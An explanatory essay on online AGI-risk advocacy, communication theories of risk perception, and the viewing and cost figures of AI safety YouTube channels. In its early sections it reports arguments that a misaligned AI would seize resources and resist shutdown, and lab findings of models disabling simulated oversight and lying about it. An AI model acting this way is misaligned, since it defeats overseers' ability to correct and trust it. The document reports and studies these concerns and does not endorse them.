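# Online Advocacy Communities, Social Media Influencers and Public Understanding of AGI Risk

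## AGI risk and the online communities that warn about it

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people, though definitions vary. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than people at nearly every intellectual task. AGI risk, also called existential risk or extinction risk, is the possibility that either one kills humanity or permanently disempowers it. A small group has discussed this possibility online since about 2000, for most of that time writing mainly for one another. More recently, many of them have turned to the general public through YouTube channels, podcasts, social media accounts and campaign groups. By November 2026, according to *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026), the subject had moved "from the margins to mainstream scientific and policy debate". It is harder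 to establish whether the advocates caused this shift or the public would have taken up the subject anyway after encountering ChatGPT and its successors.

### The argument, and who disputes it

AI companies are trying to build systems that plan, write software, persuade people and work for long stretches on their own. Those who warn about AGI risk argue that a system that did all this better than its human supervisors could also evade their supervision.

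Developers train modern AI systems by rewarding some results over others, not by writing out their goals line by line, so they cannot fully predict what goals a system will end up pursuing. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence for policymakers, gives a small example. Researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. It had learned to go to a location rather than to collect the coin, because the two were always the same in training. Specialists call a system misaligned when its goals conflict with what its developers or users intend.

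People who warn about AGI risk worry about a highly capable AI system with the wrong goal. Noah Wilson, who argues for a mass movement on AI safety, gives the example of an AI assigned to design a nuclear power plant. If it were a capable planner, it would try to get more computing power to help with the work. It would also try to prevent a shutdown, even with no wish to live, because a shutdown would end the work. Nearly every goal gives an AI the same reasons to gather resources and avoid shutdown, a pattern that theorists call instrumental convergence. The feared result is loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and people can regain it only through extreme sacrifice or not at all. Some experts think this could end in human extinction.

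The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that loss of control would also require people to put such a system where it could do damage, for example by giving it access to power grids or cloud computing and permission to act there. Experts disagree about what future systems will be able to do, whether they will tend to behave this way, and how people will deploy them. In February 2026 the report said that existing systems fell short of the abilities that loss of control would require, although models in laboratory tests had disabled simulated oversight and then made false statements about it. That judgement dates quickly because, by the report's own figures, the length of task that AI agents can complete alone has doubled about every seven months since 2019.

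In 2023 Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers for the probability that future AI advances cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. The 1,321 who answered gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). The mean is much higher because a minority gave very large numbers. Individual estimates range from 99% (the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy) to effectively zero (the neural-network pioneer Yann LeCun).

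*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports a survey of 111 people with training or experience in machine learning ("P(doom)" is slang for a person's estimate of the chance of catastrophe). Field found two clusters of belief. Some respondents see AI as a controllable tool that will have no goals of its own and that people can turn off. Others see future AI as an uncontrollable agent that will develop drives towards self-preservation. The division is not strict, since 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated, so some people must have agreed with both. About 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only the name, and the least concerned respondents were also the least familiar with such ideas. Field infers that better explanation would help. It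 might, but people who already find the danger plausible are also more likely to read about it, and a single survey with a 10% response rate cannot show which came first.

So the median researcher takes the possibility seriously but does not expect it. *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*, an April 2026 article in The Philadelphia Inquirer, compatibly reports that most experts see no scientific support for claims of *imminent* danger to humanity as a whole.

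### From mailing lists to campaign groups

In the late 1990s, some enthusiasts for far-future technology gathered on the Extropians mailing list. One of them, Eliezer Yudkowsky, wrote that most people cannot think coherently about technology too many "shock levels" beyond what they know. He then started a separate list, SL4, for the fourth and most shocking level, and AGI became its main topic, as a participant recalls in *My recollection of how this all got started*. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of the rationality community* dates the list's first email to 6 February 2000.

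That July Yudkowsky and two others founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) to reach smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible, because they assumed that greater intelligence brings greater morality. Yudkowsky came to think this completely wrong, and around 2003 the institute turned to the problem of giving such systems safe goals, according to its chief executive, Malo, in *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*.

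LessWrong's *History of Less Wrong* traces the forums to Yudkowsky's efforts to teach people to reason better. In its account, Yudkowsky found people on SL4 unable to reason in ways that seemed obvious, tried and failed to teach them Bayes' theorem (the rule for revising a probability given new evidence), and left to do research alone. When that went slowly, Yudkowsky decided to train better reasoners first, who could then become safety researchers. The group blog Overcoming Bias, which Yudkowsky wrote with the economist Robin Hanson, began in November 2006, and LessWrong followed in March 2009, according to the EA Forum. Both sites were set up to find and train recruits rather than to inform the public.

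*From Paperclips to Bombs*, a study of posts about AI risk on the forum LessWrong, cites a 2023 community survey in which the median age was 29, 89% of respondents were male at birth, and more than half worked in computing. These figures are rough, because only 558 people responded and the site gets close to 1.7 million visits a month. Moderators read every newcomer's first contribution before it appears, and the votes of established members count for more. These rules favour long, careful argument among people who already know the vocabulary.

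The Effective Altruism Forum (EA Forum) has an overlapping readership. Effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good by quantitative reasoning, supplied much of the early money and talent in AI safety. Charities post their plans on the forum, and readers criticise them in detail in the comments. *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, a sociological study, counts web forums and career advice among the main means by which this community formed and spread its ideas. An abstract of the research from Princeton CITP, a university centre for technology policy, adds that members have since moved into jobs across the technology industry, academia and policy organisations. The forums therefore gained influence well beyond their readership, though it came through these professionals.

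Explanations for lay readers came later, from people less central to the field. In January 2015 the blogger Tim Urban published the first part of *The AI Revolution* (2015) on Wait But Why, a popular site of long illustrated essays. It had 22,000 shares on social media by the time the second part came out, and Ryan predicted in an EA Forum post, also titled *The AI Revolution*, that it would be the go-to popular introduction for the next few years. That June the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI policy, recommended it as "a perfect primer for the layperson" (Guan, 2015, *Wait But Why*). On YouTube the early figure was Robert Miles, who began on the computing channel Computerphile and took up AI safety after reading Yudkowsky, according to the AGI Show. Miles told the Machine Ethics Podcast that the channel he now runs aims "a bit more at the general public".

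Institutions turned to video a decade after Urban's essay. 80,000 Hours, a careers charity from the effective altruism movement, had spent more than ten years producing newsletters, articles and very long podcasts before it launched the YouTube channel AI in Context in July 2025. In *80,000 Hours is producing AI in Context*, Chana and Floyd explain why the channel's first long video dramatised AI 2027, a forecast written as a story. They thought a video on why AI might pose an existential risk would depend more on viewers already trusting the channel, while a story could hold the attention of people who didn't know it.

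Warnings about AGI also spread through podcasts and X (formerly Twitter), which sit between online forums and broadcast media. Yudkowsky's interview on the Bankless podcast in February 2023 drew a warmer response than MIRI expected. In a comment on Malo's strategy post, one reader wrote that material from LessWrong, the EA Forum and certain Twitter accounts reaches decision-makers "surprisingly often". Another reader objected that this is no gain if the material is wrong, since blog posts are judged by whoever happens to read them rather than by specialists, as journal articles are. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* raises a similar doubt about the field, which developed its ideas outside universities.

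The campaign groups differ in whom they address. The Future of Life Institute, which organised one of the 2023 open letters, tries to influence governments, and also runs a podcast and pays for online content. PauseAI seeks volunteers. According to its *About Us* page, Joep Meindertsma put his job on hold to found the group in Utrecht in May 2023, and its first action was a protest outside Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels. A year later it coordinated protests in thirteen countries. PauseAI wants development of the most advanced AI paused until someone can show that it is safe.

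ControlAI, a British nonprofit, mainly tries to persuade legislators. Its first campaign, around the British government's AI summit in 2023, opposed any international endorsement of further scaling (building ever larger models). In *Campaign to prevent an international endorsement of further scaling*, ControlAI credits itself with keeping such language out of the summit's communiqué. Since March 2025 it has followed its Direct Institutional Plan, which *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?* describes as briefing lawmakers, officials, journalists and civil society one by one and asking each to take a public stance. ControlAI reports giving more than 100 briefings to members of Congress and their staff since mid-2025. It asks for a worldwide ban on superintelligence and declines to back measures that do not address extinction risk, such as moratoriums on data centres.

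### From persuading elites to persuading the public

For years the people who worried most about AGI deliberately kept the public out, because they thought publicity might set off the race they feared. They could point to Nick Bostrom's 2014 bestseller *Superintelligence*, which brought the worry to a wide readership and helped to motivate the founding of OpenAI. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* describes this history. Meanwhile, wealthy technology donors spent hundreds of millions of dollars on nonprofits and grants that pressed the case on elite institutions and trained people who went on to work in AI laboratories, universities, think tanks and the federal government, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer.

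MIRI's change of course is the best documented. In 2023 it put policy and communications ahead of research. Malo gives several reasons. Technical work on alignment was going too slowly to be ready in time. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were more impressive than some at the institute had expected. Lay people were also more receptive to the argument than MIRI had predicted. Yudkowsky's article in *TIME* was the magazine's most visited page for a week. Page visits show curiosity rather than agreement, so this last reason is the weakest evidence about the public, though it plainly mattered to MIRI. *MIRI's 2024 End-of-Year Update* calls catastrophe "extremely likely" unless governments suspend frontier research.

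MIRI names policymakers and their staff as its main audience. It also tries to reach the general public, reasoning that elected politicians want to please their constituents, so public demand for regulation makes regulation more likely. MIRI chose to be blunt because it believed that other groups were already offering a watered-down message and that only the full message would produce measures as drastic as it wants.

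Other advocates give their own reasons. Jeffrey Ladish, who left the AI company Anthropic and later started the research nonprofit Palisade Research, decided that the field now had plenty of findings about AI evading human control but lacked people to explain them. Andrea Miotti, ControlAI's founder, told The Philadelphia Inquirer of a "massive awareness gap with the public" and pointed out that people now get much of their information from online creators, some of whom ControlAI sponsors. Ben Cumming of the Future of Life Institute saw an opportunity in the anger at AI companies on both the left and the right. Wilson claims that, historically, institutions have responded to existential dangers when public sentiment forced them to.

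People in the field disagree about public outreach. Anton Leicht, a commentator on AI policy, told Transformer that a popular movement would take on other causes, such as child safety and data centres, and eventually drop extinction risk altogether. He also fears that a badly run movement would squander the field's credibility as a source of expertise. Alex McCoy, of the advocacy group Humans First, replied that Congress will legislate on AI in any case and that organised constituencies will shape the result. A dissenter at MIRI argued in a note to Malo's post that research was the institute's greater strength and that technical arguments to regulators and laboratories would achieve more in the short run. Much of this disagreement depends on how outreach affects the people it reaches, which none of the participants had measured precisely when they took their positions.

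### Six meanings of "public understanding"

Part of the difficulty is that "raising public understanding" can mean at least six things:

1. People have heard that AI might end in catastrophe.
2. They understand the argument, and could say, for instance, why a system with no malice might resist shutdown.
3. They think the catastrophe likely.
4. They worry about it.
5. They rank it as important beside other issues, which pollsters call salience.
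6. They act: they write to a legislator, join a group, or change a vote or a career.

The advocates focus on different items on this list. Miotti's awareness gap concerns the first, while explainers like Miles work on the second. MIRI's plan to influence politicians through their constituents needs the fifth and sixth. John Sherman, a former television producer who now runs the AI Risk Network, told Transformer that the task is less to persuade people that superintelligence is bad than to persuade them "that they can make a difference".

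A 2023 survey of American adults by the research group Rethink Priorities shows that people can expect highly intelligent AI without worrying much about its risks. Wilson reports that 67% thought it at least moderately likely that AI would become more intelligent than people, while 72% worried little or not at all about AI risks. These shares total 139%, so at least 39% of respondents must have held both views. A poll that asked only the first question would have made the public seem more worried than it was.

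Wilson concludes that people do not appreciate what smarter-than-human AI implies. That may be right, but the same survey found that people generally expected more good than harm from AI, and someone who understands the implications would give the same two answers if they thought superhuman AI would be useful or was a long way off. A video correcting a misunderstanding would help people who are confused but do little for those who simply disagree. To distinguish the two groups, a pollster would have to ask people what they think the argument for AGI risk is.

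## Theories of how online messages change public views of risk

After watching a video about AI, a person may think about the danger more often, interpret it differently, come to trust the presenter, or repeat the warning to a friend. Communication researchers have a theory for each of these effects. The theories all predate YouTube, and most of the early evidence for them concerns newspapers and television, so they may not fully apply to online creators.

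### Agenda-setting

According to agenda-setting theory, the media have more influence over which issues people consider important than over what people believe about those issues. The political scientist Bernard Cohen wrote in 1963 that the press often fails to tell people what to think but is "stunningly successful in telling its readers what to think about".

In *The Agenda-Setting Function of Mass Media*, McCombs and Shaw tested the idea during the 1968 American presidential campaign. They asked 100 undecided voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, what the government should concentrate on, regardless of what politicians were saying. They also measured how prominently nine newspapers, magazines and news programmes covered each issue. The correlation between the voters' priorities and the coverage was 0.967, where 1 would be a perfect match.

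That figure compares one town's voters as a group with nine outlets as a group on a handful of issues, and McCombs and Shaw acknowledged that it did not prove the media influenced voters. Journalists and voters might both have been reacting to the same events. McCombs and Shaw thought this implausible because voters had almost no way to observe national politics except through the media. This argument is weaker for AI, since anyone who uses a chatbot can form an opinion without a journalist or a YouTuber.

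King, Schneer and White (2017) provide stronger evidence in *How the News Media Activate Public Expression and Influence National Agendas* because they randomly assigned when stories would run. They arranged for groups drawn from 48 news outlets to publish stories on chosen subjects at those times. Over the following week, the stories added Twitter posts in the broad policy area equal to about 62.7% of one day's normal volume, or roughly 9% a day on average. So coverage causes discussion, at least among people who post about politics.

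If agenda-setting applies to AGI risk, then after a surge of coverage more people should name AI among the most important problems, even if their estimates of the chance of extinction have not changed. It would count against the theory if AI's ranking stayed the same after the surge or rose before it. The Chapel Hill voters mostly shared the priorities of the news as a whole rather than those of the news about their favoured party, and the nine outlets largely agreed on what mattered. A YouTube channel, by contrast, might set the agenda only for its subscribers.

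### Framing

Agenda-setting researchers first studied which issues people notice, and later also studied which aspects of an issue they notice. Weaver, McCombs and Shaw (2004), in *Agenda-Setting Research*, write that this change brought the field closer to the study of framing. Entman (1993), in *Framing*, gives the standard definition of framing as selecting some aspects of something and making them more prominent, in a way that promotes a particular account of the problem, its cause, its morality or its remedy. American news during the Cold War, for example, presented a foreign civil war as the problem, communist rebels as the cause, their aggression as the wrong, and American support for the other side as the remedy. A campaign video about superintelligence can likewise present loss of control as the problem, competition between companies as the cause, recklessness as the wrong, and a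 ban as the remedy.

Entman illustrates the power of framing with an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. They asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease expected to kill 600, one with a certain result and the other a gamble. When the certain result was described as "200 people will be saved", 72% chose it. When the same result was described as "400 people will die", 22% did.

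Advocates rarely choose between two descriptions of the same risk. A video about extinction and a video about lost jobs describe different harms, so viewers who respond more to the one about jobs may think job losses are more likely. In a closer copy of the disease experiment, experimenters would tell some people that the median AI researcher sees a 5% chance of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, and tell others that the same researcher sees a 95% chance of avoiding both. If framing matters here, the two groups should differ in how much they support restrictions on AI.

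Entman adds that a frame in a text may have no influence on its audience, because people's existing beliefs affect what they notice and remember. Evidence that a channel constantly discusses extinction therefore does not show what its viewers think. Poll questions also contain frames. Entman cites surveys in which a majority supported the rights of people with AIDS when the question stressed civil liberties, and a majority supported mandatory testing when it stressed public health. Two polls on AI with different wording could likewise suggest a change of opinion that never happened.

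### Opinion leaders and familiar strangers

Many people hear about an issue from someone they know rather than from the media. In the two-step flow of communication, ideas pass from the media to opinion leaders, and from them to people who follow the media less closely. In *His Master's Voice* (2022), the sociologist Katz recalls that the hypothesis grew from a suspicion that everyday opinion leaders followed political messages more closely than the people they influenced. Katz had reviewed several follow-up studies in *The Two-Step Flow of Communication* (1957) and judged the hypothesis "largely corroborated and considerably refined".

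Those opinion leaders were people their followers knew. A creator is a stranger to nearly every viewer, but may not feel like one. In 1956 Donald Horton and Richard Wohl described how radio, television and film give audiences what seems like a face-to-face relationship with a performer, which they called para-social. Reagle's *Parasocial relationships, ‘stans’, and ‘try guys’* quotes their account of the "illusion of intimacy" that performers work to create, which is an illusion because the relationship is one-sided. AURA Lab's *Parasocial interaction* points out that live streaming complicates this, because a streamer can answer some viewers in the chat.

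For *How social media creators shape mass politics*, Chmel, Kim and colleagues encouraged Americans aged 18 to 45 to follow five progressive-minded creators on Instagram, TikTok or YouTube between August and December 2024. Some participants received recommendations for creators who mostly discussed politics, and others for creators who mostly did not. Gizmodo reported the result under the headline *‘Non-Political’ Creators Have Outsized Influence on Audience’s Politics, Study Finds*. This suggests that a warning about AGI might be more persuasive on a science or comedy channel than on a channel devoted to AI safety. However, the experiment concerned party politics during an election, and an unfamiliar argument about future machines may not spread in the same way.

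If attachment to creators makes their messages more persuasive, the same script should persuade a creator's regular viewers more than it persuades people who have never seen that creator. Testing this requires random assignment, because regular viewers may already have agreed with the message. The two-step flow theory predicts that, among people who never watched the video, those with a friend who watched it will change their views more than those without one. If they do, view counts understate the video's influence.

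### The social amplification of risk

Experts and the public often disagree about which risks deserve attention. In *The Social Amplification of Risk*, Kasperson, Renn and colleagues (1988) give the example of the 1979 Three Mile Island nuclear accident, which was unlikely to kill anyone through radiation but led to stricter regulation and greater opposition to nuclear power worldwide. Meanwhile, the public showed little interest in well-documented dangers such as indoor radon and driving without a seat belt.

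Kasperson and colleagues compare information about risk to a signal passing through amplifiers. Scientists, news media, activist groups, opinion leaders, friends and public agencies each pick out part of the message, interpret it, attach values to it and pass it on. The signal can grow or fade at each stage. They expect it to grow when there is a lot of information, when experts dispute the facts, when the presentation is dramatic, and when the words carry strong associations, as "mushroom cloud" does for nuclear energy. The effects can then spread to bystanders. After Switzerland destroyed 200 tons of contaminated Vacherin Mont d'Or, worldwide consumption of the cheese fell by more than 25%, and the drop included cheese from producers who had nothing to do with the contamination.

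They also argue that people treat some events as signs of worse to come. A train crash that kills many people may cause little wider alarm because people understand trains, but a small accident in an unfamiliar technology can alarm them far more because it suggests that nobody has the technology under control. A company official's resignation on grounds of conscience can also be such a sign, since it suggests that managers are hiding something.

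The framework's weakness is that it can fit almost any outcome, since any rise in concern counts as amplification and any fall as attenuation. The James Hutton Institute's *It was titanic* notes that critics have asked from the start whether amplification means that coverage is out of proportion to the risk or that the risk itself grows. This is a particular problem for AGI, because experts' estimates run from near zero to near certainty, leaving no agreed level against which to measure exaggeration. Kasperson and colleagues themselves offered only a "fledgling conceptual framework" and rejected the idea of a "true" risk that society then distorts.

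A more specific prediction is that a warning about AGI should change in a consistent direction as people retell it. Jagiello and Hills (2018) describe an experiment by Moussaïd and co-workers in which perceived risk grew as a message on a controversial topic passed along a chain of people. A safety researcher's resignation should also raise concern more than an equally publicised essay making the same argument. Where people already fear AI, a public quarrel between experts should make them more worried, even if one side is reassuring. If retelling changed nothing and all warnings with equal audiences had equal effects, the amplifiers would have no effect.

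### Why blunt warnings might fail

All these theories allow that an extinction warning could succeed. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) accept that the danger is real and want the public to demand regulation, but they argue that three features of human psychology will make such warnings fail with most people.

The first is avoidance of death. This explanation is based on terror management theory, which holds that reminders of death make people anxious and that they respond by defending their self-esteem and existing worldview. The cited research, which includes work on reluctance to discuss death in cancer care and on advertisements that remind people of death, supports the claim that people often avoid the subject of their own death. It is much weaker support for the claim that they will reject a warning about everybody's death that comes with a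 proposal for preventing it. People who respond by clinging to their worldview may also already be hostile to technology companies, in which case the warning could harden their support for regulation.

Trippenbach and colleagues single out the phrase "if anyone builds it, everyone dies" as likely to trigger dismissal. It is the title of a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, which was the focus of the Harvard event studied in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*. Among attendees with little prior familiarity, 60% raised their estimate of the risk and none lowered it, which is the opposite of defensive rejection. But people who avoid thinking about death would probably have stayed at home, so the result is weak evidence about whether a blunt title puts people off before they hear the argument.

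The second proposed barrier is poor intuition for exponential growth. The cited research gives solid evidence that this bias exists, even among highly educated people who know about it. If the length of task that AI agents can complete doubles every seven months, it will be 32 times as long after 35 months. Someone who expects each seven months to add the same amount as the first will expect it to be only six times as long. The bias could well explain why people think AGI is further off than forecasters do. It does not explain why they would doubt that AGI is dangerous, since the argument that a system may learn the wrong goal does not involve exponential growth.

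The third is the lack of any link to the listener's own life. Trippenbach and colleagues call this the self-reference effect, which they define as a tendency to *remember* information better when it relates to oneself. Remembering a message is different from believing it or being willing to act on it, so the research supports their conclusion only indirectly. They also count *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war, as a success in moving public opinion. They explain this success by arguing that nuclear war was not remote from viewers' experience, because millions remembered the Second World War and schoolchildren saw pictures of Hiroshima. But no American under 38 in 1983 had lived through any of that war. If pictures in a classroom were enough to make the danger feel personal to them, a good film or video about AI might be enough too.

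Trippenbach and colleagues concede that they are inferring, without direct experimental support, that terror management and self-reference apply to AI. Extinction came last of six themes in their message test, but the test compared how much the messages appealed to people, not why. Their other main evidence is that years of prominent warnings have not produced a mass movement. That could equally be because people think extinction is unlikely, or because nobody has given them anything useful to do about it.

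### Experience and events as a rival explanation

Creators may have little effect on public concern in either direction. People may worry about AI because they use it at work, see their children talk to chatbots and read about accidents, and creators may make videos about it because their audiences are already worried. If so, these experiences would explain a rise in both concern and viewing figures.

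Search data give this some support. Trippenbach and colleagues found that Google searches for "AI suicide" jumped when the news reported deaths linked to chatbots, including that of 16-year-old Adam Raine in August 2025. Searches for "AI extinction" had a smaller peak at the same time, which they attribute to the suicide story. But searches for "AI extinction" had also peaked in May 2023, when prominent researchers and executives signed a statement on extinction risk, so deliberate warnings can attract attention too. News events are also not wholly separate from the people who report them, since almost everyone who knows about Raine's death learned of it from journalists, creators or friends.

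First-hand experience may also produce a different kind of worry. In *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse*, Zhu, Coifman and Jin (2026) analysed posts from two Reddit forums, r/AIDangers and r/ChatbotAddiction. About 39% of the posts concerned dependency, recovery, coping or mental health, and 12% concerned alignment and existential risk. These shares are weak evidence about the wider public, because including a forum about addiction guaranteed many posts on that subject. But the posts do show that people can be seriously troubled by AI without having AGI in mind.

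Kasperson and colleagues observed that direct experience of a hazard can reassure people, as with driving, or alarm them, as with floods. People can also interpret the same experience differently. When a chatbot makes an absurd mistake, one user may conclude that AI is too stupid to be dangerous and another that its makers cannot control it. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that reactions to AI will depend crucially on such interpretations, as well as on what the technology does. Creators could therefore influence views of risk by telling people what their experience means, even if the experience comes first.

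Several kinds of evidence could help to separate the explanations:

- **Timing.** If creators cause concern, it should rise after a major video or campaign, including in weeks with no important AI release or accident. If they reflect it, concern should rise first and the videos should follow.
- **Exposure.** Researchers could randomly encourage some people to follow AI safety creators, as Chmel and colleagues did with political ones. Both groups would live through the same news and have access to the same chatbots, so a lasting difference between them would be due to the creators.
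- **Content.** Using a chatbot might make someone worry about their job, but it is unlikely to teach them why a system with no wish to live would resist shutdown. If viewers can explain that argument and similar non-viewers cannot, the videos probably taught it.
- **Place.** Countries with the same AI products but few creators warning about AGI offer a comparison. Similar trends in concern there would favour experience and events.

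How much of a national trend creators caused depends on how many people they reach as well as how much they change viewers' minds, so an experiment alone would not be enough to determine it. Suppose a video increases the share of its viewers who are worried by five percentage points, and 2% of adults watch it. National concern would rise by a tenth of a point, too little for an ordinary poll to detect. If concern rose by ten points over the same period, nearly all of the increase would have to come from other messages, from viewers persuading people who had not watched, or from AI itself.

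## Audience and cost records of AI safety channels

Several creators have built their own audiences for warnings about AGI. Their income comes mostly from grants, advertising or a charity salary. They disclose more about their spending than YouTubers usually do, because many of their donors come from effective altruism and want to know how much good each dollar did. Much of the data comes from Marcus Abramovitch and Austin Chen (2025), who collected viewing and spending figures for *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?* They also posted the analysis on the EA Forum as *Early work on "GiveWell for AI Safety"*, where some of the creators they ranked corrected or disputed it.

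### The channels and who pays for them

Robert Miles, who explains technical ideas to the camera, has made videos on AI safety for about ten years. He paid for the early ones himself and started asking for grants around 2018. In a comment on the EA Forum version, Miles reported that viewers had spent 773,130 hours on his own channel by September 2025. He estimated that his videos for Computerphile, which is not his channel, had drawn another 1.6 million hours, or about two-thirds of the combined total.

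Rational Animations, which makes animated explainers and stories, told Abramovitch that it had received and spent $4,395,132 in grants, more than all the other channels in the analysis combined. At least $2.785 million came from Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), a large funder in effective altruism.

Drew Spartz, who makes the channel Species, first covered AI industry news and has lately turned to stories about how a superhuman AI might take over. By September 2025 he had spent $100,000 on the channel's videos, plus a year of his own time, which Abramovitch counted as another $100,000. In April 2026 The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that Species had more than 300,000 subscribers and that one video had reached 10 million views after Spartz changed its title. YouTube advertising earns him roughly $4 to $7 per thousand views, so 10 million views could bring in $40,000 to $70,000.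 That would cover a good part of the channel's costs, but few videos are that popular.

AI in Context belongs to 80,000 Hours, which pays for its staff and production. Aric Floyd, a former actor, presents its long documentaries. The first, *We're Not Ready for Superintelligence*, came out in July 2025. This 34-minute film about the AI 2027 scenario had nearly two million views in its first week, according to 80,000 Hours. The charity announced the film to its 500,000 newsletter subscribers, an advantage few new channels have.

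Siliconversations explains AI risk in simple cartoons. By autumn 2025, its videos on the subject had about two million views, and the channel had received money from the Future of Life Institute. On Doom Debates, Liron Shapira argues with guests about whether AI will destroy humanity. The show had about one view per dollar, the fewest of any channel in the analysis, though much of its cost is the value of unpaid time.

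The X account AI Notkilleveryoneism Memes takes its name from a half-joking term for trying to stop AI from killing everyone. It posts easily shared jokes and images, and a public collection of AI safety memes announced on the EA Forum draws mostly on its work. Abramovitch and Chen counted only videos, so their comparison leaves out the account's audience, including people who saw its jokes in group chats.

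### Viewer-minutes per dollar

Abramovitch and Chen wanted to compare how much good different AI safety projects do with the same money, as the charity evaluator GiveWell does for global health. Both are involved in Manifund, a site where donors fund projects, including several AI safety videos, so they had a practical reason to ask which channels were worth funding and some stake in the answer.

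Their measure is:

**quality-adjusted viewer-minutes per dollar = (views × length × share watched × Qa × Qf × Qm) ÷ cost**

A video's total viewing time is its number of views multiplied by its length and the average share watched. The AI 2027 film is 34 minutes long and had 8.9 million views by December 2025, and viewers watched 29% of it on average. That gives about 88 million viewer-minutes, close to the 84 million (1.4 million hours) that the channel reports in *Retrospective and Learnings from AI in Context's First Two Videos* (2025). The film cost about $160,000, so the channel's total works out to about 525 viewer-minutes per dollar, or $0.11 per hour of viewing.

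Even this figure depends on how staff time is valued. Direct costs were about $50,000, and the retrospective values the roughly 450 hours of staff work at about $110,000. Abramovitch instead used a figure of about $75,000 from Floyd, which gives 667 viewer-minutes per dollar for the same viewing.

The other three terms are the evaluator's opinions:

- **Audience quality (Qa)** is 1 for a person chosen at random from the whole world, and higher for someone with more influence or more to contribute. Most channels should score between 1 and 10, though Abramovitch suggests that an audience consisting only of the American president might score a billion.
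- **Fidelity (Qf)** combines how well a minute of video conveys its message with how important that message is. An average minute of a Robert Miles video scores 1.
- **Alignment of message (Qm)** runs from 1, for the message the donor most wants viewers to hear, to −1, for its opposite. Donors who most want viewers to change career, and who value a call to pause AI half as much, would give the call to pause 0.5.

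Fidelity and alignment overlap, because a donor who thinks a message is unimportant may mark it down on both. Abramovitch gave AI in Context a fidelity of 0.5, which reduces its 525 viewer-minutes per dollar to about 262. If its message is fully aligned, an audience quality of 2 brings the score back to 525, and an audience quality of 12 raises it to 3,150 for the same film and viewers.

Abramovitch concluded that good AI safety channels produce 150 to 300 quality-adjusted viewer-minutes per dollar. He calculated that paying people the average world wage to watch would buy ten minutes per dollar, and that YouTube or Super Bowl advertising would buy about eight. This comparison overstates the channels' advantage, because their scores include a multiplier of at least 2 for audience quality and the wage and YouTube figures include none, though he did suggest tripling the Super Bowl figure because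 its viewers are mostly American. But the AI 2027 film far outperforms all of these alternatives without any weighting, so the conclusion that a successful video is a cheap way to get attention does not depend on the weights.

### How the weights change the ranking

Comparisons between the channels are much less reliable. Abramovitch rated Miles's audience at 12 and Rational Animations's at 4. He first estimated that Miles had produced 31.6 million viewer-minutes for about $1 million, or 32 viewer-minutes per dollar. Multiplying by 12 gives about 380, well above the range for a good channel. A rating of 4 would give about 126, below the range.

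The 12 came from asking about 50 people which AI safety YouTubers they watched or liked. Everyone named Miles first, and three said they worked in AI safety because of his videos. Abramovitch met most of them at a San Francisco workspace and a local social evening, and he accepts that this biased the sample towards the AI safety community. Their answers show that Miles is well known among such people, but not what share of his viewers are like them, which is needed to rate his whole audience.

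Michaël Trazzi, who runs the interview channel The Inside View and posts clips on TikTok, made a similar objection, that Miles's name comes to mind first because he was the first AI safety YouTuber and shows his face. Trazzi also thought Rational Animations deserved better than eighth place because it had the most views. Abramovitch replied that the channel ranked low because of its spending, and that it came eighth with or without the quality weights. This answers the complaint about its rank, but not the one about the threefold difference in audience quality.

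Trazzi also disputed the ratings of The Inside View. Abramovitch put the channel's overall quality at 0.2, a sixtieth of Miles's, while Trazzi estimated 2.7. The channel's second most watched video was an interview with Miles, and The Cognitive Revolution, a podcast that had republished one of Trazzi's interviews, received a quality rating twelve times as high. For the TikTok clips, Trazzi first proposed a fidelity of 0.9, then halved it after another commenter doubted that people scrolling through short videos take in that much. Creators have an interest in their own scores, but the exchange also shows that an informed person's rating can change a lot within a few comments.

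### Errors in the data

Some of the disagreement was about facts. The first version of the analysis gave Trazzi's TikTok account 18 viewer-minutes per dollar. Trazzi added up TikTok's records and found 4.15 million viewer-minutes over about three months, which is 160 per dollar. Abramovitch said he had asked for viewer-minutes but received only views, so he had estimated the minutes. They also disagreed about the cost. Trazzi counted $8,000 for four weeks of funded work, while Abramovitch counted $26,000 for all thirteen weeks, because otherwise creators could improve their scores by not paying themselves.

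The figures for the Future of Life Institute's podcast were less accurate. Abramovitch credited it with 17 million views at a cost of $500,000, but that view count covered the institute's entire channel. Trazzi put the podcast's own views at about one million, since films about autonomous weapons and nuclear war accounted for some 12 million of the total. Abramovitch said this entry involved the most estimating and hoped to correct it when the institute replied.

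Where creators had not supplied data, Abramovitch assumed that the average viewer watched 33% of a video. For Trazzi's most viewed podcasts, the average was 12%, which suggests that watch time estimated this way for long podcasts is almost three times the true figure.

The error becomes much larger when a channel buys its views. YouTube advertising costs about $0.03 per view, by Abramovitch's figures, and such a view lasts about 15 seconds. If a podcaster pays that price to promote an hour-long episode, an evaluator who assumes viewers watch a third of it will credit each view with about 20 minutes. Leaving out production costs, the evaluator will calculate about 660 viewer-minutes per dollar, more than the AI 2027 film achieved, when the true figure would be about eight. Trazzi suspected that several podcasts in the ranking had bought views, because they had far fewer likes than videos with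 that many views normally get.

Abramovitch replied that advertising is a legitimate way to reach people and that a channel's costs already include what it spends on ads. That is a good answer when the watch time comes from YouTube's records, but not when an evaluator has guessed it. Chen agreed with another commenter that ads reach less interested viewers by default, and thought the open question was how much to discount them.

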